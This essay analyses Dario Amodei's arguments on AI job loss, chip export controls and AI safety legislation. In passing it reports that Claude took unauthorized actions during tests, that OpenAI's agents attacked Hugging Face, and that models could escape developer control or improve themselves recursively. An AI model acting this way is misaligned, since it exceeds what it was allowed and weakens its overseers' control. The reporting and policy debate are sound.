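Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, argues that AI will create more jobs by increasing demand for labor. He bases this on the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because coal power became cheaper and people found more uses for it. Slok applies the same reasoning to labor (Fortune, 2026). David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, argues from history, noting that US civilian employment has grown by 145 percent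 since 1962 despite computers, email and much else.

Whether Slok is right about a given profession depends on how strongly its customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI makes lawyers ten times as productive and their fees fall to a tenth. The number of lawyers stays the same only if clients buy ten times as much legal work. If productivity rises by a factor k, prices fall to 1/k of their previous level, and ε is the price elasticity of demand, then the number of jobs is multiplied by k^(ε−1). With k = 10, an elasticity of 1.5 roughly triples the number of lawyers, while an elasticity of 0.5 cuts it by about two-thirds. Slok points to radiologists and call center workers, whose numbers have held steady or grown. But juniors can lose out even in a growing profession if AI takes over the work they used to learn on.

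Amodei accepts that new jobs replaced the ones lost to earlier technologies. He doubts this will happen again because AI is faster and broader. Breadth is the more serious problem, since he concedes that speed alone would mean only an unusually painful transition. Farmers could move to factories because farm machinery couldn't do factory work. But entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law draw on similar general abilities, so a machine that can do one can probably do the others. It could also do many of the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones. He also fears that AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, and that the people it displaces first will be those who find it hardest to retrain.

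All this assumes that AI leaves few tasks for people to do. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, emphasized the tasks that remain in an essay that Lichtenberg (2026) covered in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. McCrory found no occupation in the Labor Department's database for which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needed people to direct the AI and catch its errors. Even a small share of the work can keep many people employed. In Amodei's example, a machine makes widgets but people still load the raw material, which takes 1 percent of the effort of making widgets by hand, so the same workers can make a hundred times as many.

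He answers that AI companies look for gaps at every release, collect tasks that expose them, and train the next model on those tasks. Image models used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought they always would. This is a good reply for weaknesses that are easy to spot and score, but it is less convincing for a model's poor judgment about its own work, which Epoch AI still found in the best models in November 2026.

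Even if AI becomes better at everything, the law of comparative advantage suggests that people will still have something to sell, because an AI's time is best spent where its lead is greatest, leaving the rest to humans. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, the small costs of dealing with people could cancel the gain, and that wages could be very low even if they didn't. He expects humans to keep doing physical work for a while, but not for long, because AI will speed up robotics. He is least sure about jobs that need a human touch, though he says that his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, found Claude's bedside manner better than her care providers'.

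### What has happened to employment so far

By mid-2026, AI had not visibly affected US unemployment, which stood at 4.2 percent in June. McCrory found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks Claude often automates, relative to less exposed workers. He did not expect AI to raise the overall rate noticeably within a year. According to Rogelberg, the Yale Budget Lab found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from exposed jobs stay unemployed. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes *The Economist*'s figure of roughly 3 million white-collar jobs added in the US over about the same period.

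Slok, Apollo's chief economist, went further and said there was "zero evidence" of job losses from AI (Burleigh, 2026). He relied on data from the payroll company ADP, which showed that private employers added almost 110,000 jobs in April, according to TechSpot. Total employment can rise while AI destroys jobs, as long as other hiring is larger. Slok attributes part of the hiring to the boom in AI spending. He has also compared AI to the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted in May, he wrote that AI was "following the same playbook", this time with office work.

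Layoff counts are also an unreliable measure of jobs lost to AI. Burleigh cites an estimate that employers linked 55,000 US job cuts to AI in 2025, or 4.5 percent of the year's 1.2 million. The figure may be too high, because some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". It may also be too low, because it doesn't include jobs lost when companies stop hiring graduates.

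Amodei's forecast has the most support in hiring. In its policy framework, Anthropic reports weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the most exposed US occupations. It cites a 2025 paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, "Canaries in the Coal Mine", and a 2026 study by Massenkoff and McCrory, "Labor market impacts of AI". McCrory wrote in July that hiring of young people in such jobs had softened over the past year. This is compatible with his finding on unemployment, because US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so graduates who have never had a job aren't counted in any occupation. The cause is less certain, since companies that overhired during the pandemic would also be hiring fewer graduates.

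Softer hiring is far less severe than the loss of half of all entry-level jobs. Lichtenberg thinks McCrory's results undercut Amodei's description of AI as a "general labor substitute", but Amodei was describing powerful AI, which does not exist yet. The results are more relevant to the unemployment forecast. The June unemployment rate would have to more than double to reach even 10 percent by May 2030. If McCrory is right about the coming year, nearly all of that rise would have to happen in under three years.

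### His remedies

In 2025 Amodei suggested to Axios a "token tax" that would redistribute perhaps 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn from use of their models. His January 2026 essay first proposes measuring job losses, because governments can't respond well to losses they can't see. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people in different occupations use Claude. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, the essay also proposes that companies use AI to do new things rather than just to cut costs, and that they reassign employees rather than fire them. In the long run, companies might keep paying people whose work they no longer need. The essay also proposes progressive taxation to spread the gains more widely.

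By June he had added wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paying job, and tax breaks for employers that keep their staff. If demand for labor fell permanently, he would support a universal basic income, paid for by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

Anthropic's framework, from the same month, ties the response to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, the government would introduce wage insurance, give tax credits to firms that redeploy workers, and start building investment accounts for all Americans. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits, and Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement. A further tier covers an economy in which work no longer provides most people's income. The unemployment rate is a weak trigger because, if the damage begins with hiring, it could stay near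 5 percent while graduates struggle for years, although Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages and labor force participation. The evidence for wage insurance is mixed, with better results in the US than in Canada or Germany.

These measures deal with income, but at Davos Amodei also raised self-worth. He wrote in June that meaning and purpose matter more than money, but that policy can only give society time to work them out. He is optimistic, because people still devote their lives to chess and Go although machines play both better. But chess players choose to play, whereas many people value their jobs because somebody needs the work done.

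## What he asked of governments on chips and safety

On 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump's inauguration, Amodei told Bloomberg News in Davos that he hoped the new administration would keep Joe Biden's restrictions on selling AI chips to China. He feared that an authoritarian government would gain control of advanced AI. "I'm very worried about 1984 scenarios, or worse," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says OpenAI's 'Stargate' Venture Seems 'Chaotic'*.

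He was much calmer about safety rules. Trump had just rescinded a 2023 executive order that required AI companies to share safety test results for powerful systems with the federal government. Amodei thought the order was good but "didn't do much", and he called its repeal "not a big deal". He welcomed Trump's plans for more energy capacity and wanted quicker permits. He was less impressed by Stargate, the $500 billion data center venture that Trump had announced with OpenAI and others the day before, because he couldn't tell how much money anyone had committed.

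Over the next two years he kept asking for tight chip controls, for much the same reasons. His views on safety law changed a great deal, and by November 2026 he wanted Congress to set a speed limit for AI development.

### Why he fears AI in the hands of a dictator

On the Forum panel the next day, Thompson asked whether AI would do more for democracy or for authoritarian rule. Amodei began with the limit on a dictator's power that comes from depending on police officers, soldiers and informers to watch and arrest opponents, since some of them may refuse or change sides. In Digital Watch's transcript, Amodei says this dependence "has limited how terrible the dictatorship can be", and that AI could remove some of the limits. He imagined China with the country of geniuses and asked what 10 million such minds could do for a surveillance state. They might also run fleets of drones and analyze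 intelligence well enough to give autocracies a military advantage.

If Amodei is right, it matters a lot who gets such a system first. Dictatorships often fall when the people they rely on stop cooperating, and a government that no longer needed them might never fall. In June 2026 he wrote that this kind of repression could be permanent. He also compared a country with powerful AI fighting one three years behind to World War II marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

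Amodei's argument is not specific to China, and he told the panel that he also worried about threats to democracies from within. In the June essay he warned that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse. He suggested giving courts or a legal panel an off switch for autonomous weapons, and banning their use at home. Chip controls do not address this domestic danger. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described his position more critically, as a preference for all-powerful American-owned AI over all-powerful Chinese-owned AI.

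The controls may not do much to limit surveillance in China either. Recognizing faces and reading messages takes far less capable AI than a "country of geniuses", so a government could do a lot of what he described with the chips it already has. Military advantage is a stronger argument for controls.

### How the controls are meant to work

In the week of Davos, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model roughly as good as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on. Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent, and some people concluded that US chip controls had failed. Amodei argued days later in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made the controls even more important.

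He argued first that DeepSeek's low cost was normal. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should by then have cost three or four times less. He judged V3 to be worse by about a factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would have fit the trend. If "a few tens of millions" means $30 million, V3 cost five times less than Sonnet.

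He then argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips. Smarter models are worth so much more that companies spend the savings on training them, and total spending keeps rising. Each chip also yields more intelligence than it did a year earlier, so a country that can't get chips misses out on more.

Amodei expected powerful AI to take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. If China got millions of chips, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of it to the military. If it didn't, only the US and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while.

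Amodei's own numbers give a rough idea of how long a lead in chips might last. If costs fall fourfold each year, a country with 1/k of the computing power reaches a given level of AI ln k / ln 4 years later, so a tenfold disadvantage means a delay of about 20 months. Amodei guessed that the big US companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. That implies a delay of 6 to 10 months, close to the 7 to 10 months by which he thought DeepSeek trailed. The match may be a coincidence, and the formula assumes that both sides find the same improvements at the same time. Still, the calculation suggests that even strict controls only delay a rival. The case for a lasting lead depends on Amodei's hope that the leader could extend a temporary advantage by using AI to build better AI.

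DeepSeek reportedly owned three kinds of Nvidia chips. Some were H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China. Others were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall just within the 2022 limits and which the US banned in 2023. The rest were H20s, which were still legal. Amodei took this mix as a sign that regulators were closing loopholes, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. It could also be a sign that regulators always acted too late. He wanted them to ban the H20 too, because it is good at running models, and training a reasoning model involves running it a lot.

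### Huawei, Nvidia and the race

Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for Huawei, its Chinese competitor. When ChinaTalk put this to Amodei soon after the essay, he conceded that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. He called this "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest, and because the US also restricted the equipment China would need to make competitive chips.

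This reply depends on his forecast. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, it hardly matters who makes the best chips in 2037. But if it takes until the late 2030s, the export controls will have helped to build a Chinese chip industry in time for the contest they were meant to help the United States win.

The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, also asked how someone who had warned about racing could favor a policy that treats China as an opponent in a race. Amodei said the most dangerous race is a close one, because neither side can risk stopping to check its work. With a two-year lead, the US might use six months of it to make its systems safe. He said a country can gain a lead by speeding up or by holding the other side back, but only the second leaves more time for caution. No law binds both superpowers the way a US law can bind every company in the country. He expected treaties to make AI perhaps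 10 percent safer, which he thought worthwhile.

He didn't really address the possibility that chip controls make China less willing to cooperate. He did say that compelling evidence that AI threatened everyone might change both governments' minds, and he told people who wanted a pause that finding it should be their main task. By September 2026 Amodei thought the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was serious enough to justify slowing down, and he also called for coordination with China. That same month, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. So some cooperation has been possible alongside chip controls, though a hotline is much less than a joint slowdown.

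### What Washington did about chips

A week before Trump took office, Biden's administration published the AI diffusion rule, which limited sales of advanced chips to most countries and let only close allies buy freely. It also made it harder for Chinese companies to get chips through front companies abroad, a practice Amodei wanted to end. On the Davos panel, Alphabet's Ruth Porat agreed with him that the US had to stay ahead but raised concerns about the rule. Heads of state had told her they wanted to work with American companies and would find other partners if they couldn't. Trump's administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

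The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, as Amodei had urged, but relented that summer. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to permit them. Amodei, back in Davos that month, called the decision "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026).

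The comparison is exaggerated. Most H200s would do ordinary commercial work, and no single chip is dangerous. But by his reasoning, the danger comes from very large numbers of chips in 2026 and 2027, when China would be using these. Anthropic also benefits from anything that holds back Chinese competitors, so his motives aren't purely strategic.

The US still restricted exports of frontier chips and chipmaking equipment to China in late 2026, but Amodei wanted Congress to go further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei was backing at the end of November: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. As first introduced, AI Overwatch would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales, and Chip Security would require exported chips to reveal their location.

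In December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, about the same gap that Amodei estimated in January 2025. He hoped China might fall years behind if it ran short of chips, but that has not happened. It is hard to say how much the export controls contributed to the gap, because Washington loosened and tightened them several times in between.

### From disclosure to testing

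Amodei asked governments for little safety legislation in 2025. He explained in the June 2026 essay that nobody then knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the worst of them. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95 percent of the effort, while the policy left out some of the biggest risks.

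He therefore supported transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Anthropic helped pass SB 53 in California and RAISE in New York, and later SB 315 in Illinois. It also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation with no federal law to replace it.

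Given all this, his remark about Biden's executive order seems odd, because the order had also required a form of disclosure. He may have thought the order was too weak for its loss to matter, and he may also have been avoiding a quarrel with a new administration that Anthropic was already talking to about AI policy.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were plain enough for binding rules. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He wanted AI regulated the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, which it can ground if they are unsafe. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government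 could block a model that failed. The testers would be either a public agency or private organizations that the government authorized and inspected.

Amodei told ABC News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployment "in a narrow way". In the essay, he asked for protection against political favoritism in the use of that power.

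### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

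Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and finds it much weaker. These are the main complaints he reports:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no license and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
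- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm done by blocking the model, but the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm of letting the model out.
- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.
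- The Commerce Department could never set safety standards, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

Hashim did prefer Anthropic's draft on a few points, including companies' security and the risks of automated AI research.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the bill represented what the company had been advocating since June. The bill only partly matches Amodei's essay. He had asked for limits on the government's power, and a court is one way to provide them. But he had also said the government should authorize and inspect private evaluators, which is different from letting them certify themselves. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

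Amodei went much further on 30 November. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to do more in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from being sued. The leak probably contributed to this big change from his position six weeks earlier.

### The charge that rules would favor Anthropic

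Other critics think Amodei wants regulation because it would protect his company's lead. Testing and security rules cost money, which established companies can afford more easily than challengers. A general slowdown would also tend to keep companies in their current order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raises a similar suspicion about Anthropic's call for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed for a share sale at a valuation near $1 trillion. In September, Amodei gave such critics some support by writing that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

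But the leaked bill is poor evidence for this charge. Self-certified audits would be cheap for Anthropic's rivals too, and the limits on blocking models would protect every developer. Hashim offers a better explanation, that Anthropic was trying to protect itself from a government whose executive branch had already targeted it. The charge is more plausible for the slowdown, which would hold back whoever was trying to catch up.

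### Slowing down

In the November essay, Amodei proposed a five-part law. Companies would assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors with little or no human involvement, and would slow frontier AI development more generally. He still rejected a complete stop, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believed companies could build it safely.

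He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. By September 2026 he considered models "an almost endless gold mine" for that research, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic made a small start by itself. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to strengthen its safeguards first. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 people to safety work, and quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". This was Anthropic's second slowdown of the year. According to Axios, by the start of September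 it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions during tests, and had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

Six weeks may be substantial for a company in a close commercial race, but it does little for everyone else because other companies can keep training their models in the meantime. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) after the earlier pause that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

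A law could bind every American company, but it would not slow China down. When Amodei defended chip controls in early 2025, he imagined a two-year lead over China, with six months of it used for safety. A lead of some months leaves much less time for that. By September 2026 he wanted an extra year or two, which would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. The three chip bills are meant to provide those other ways.
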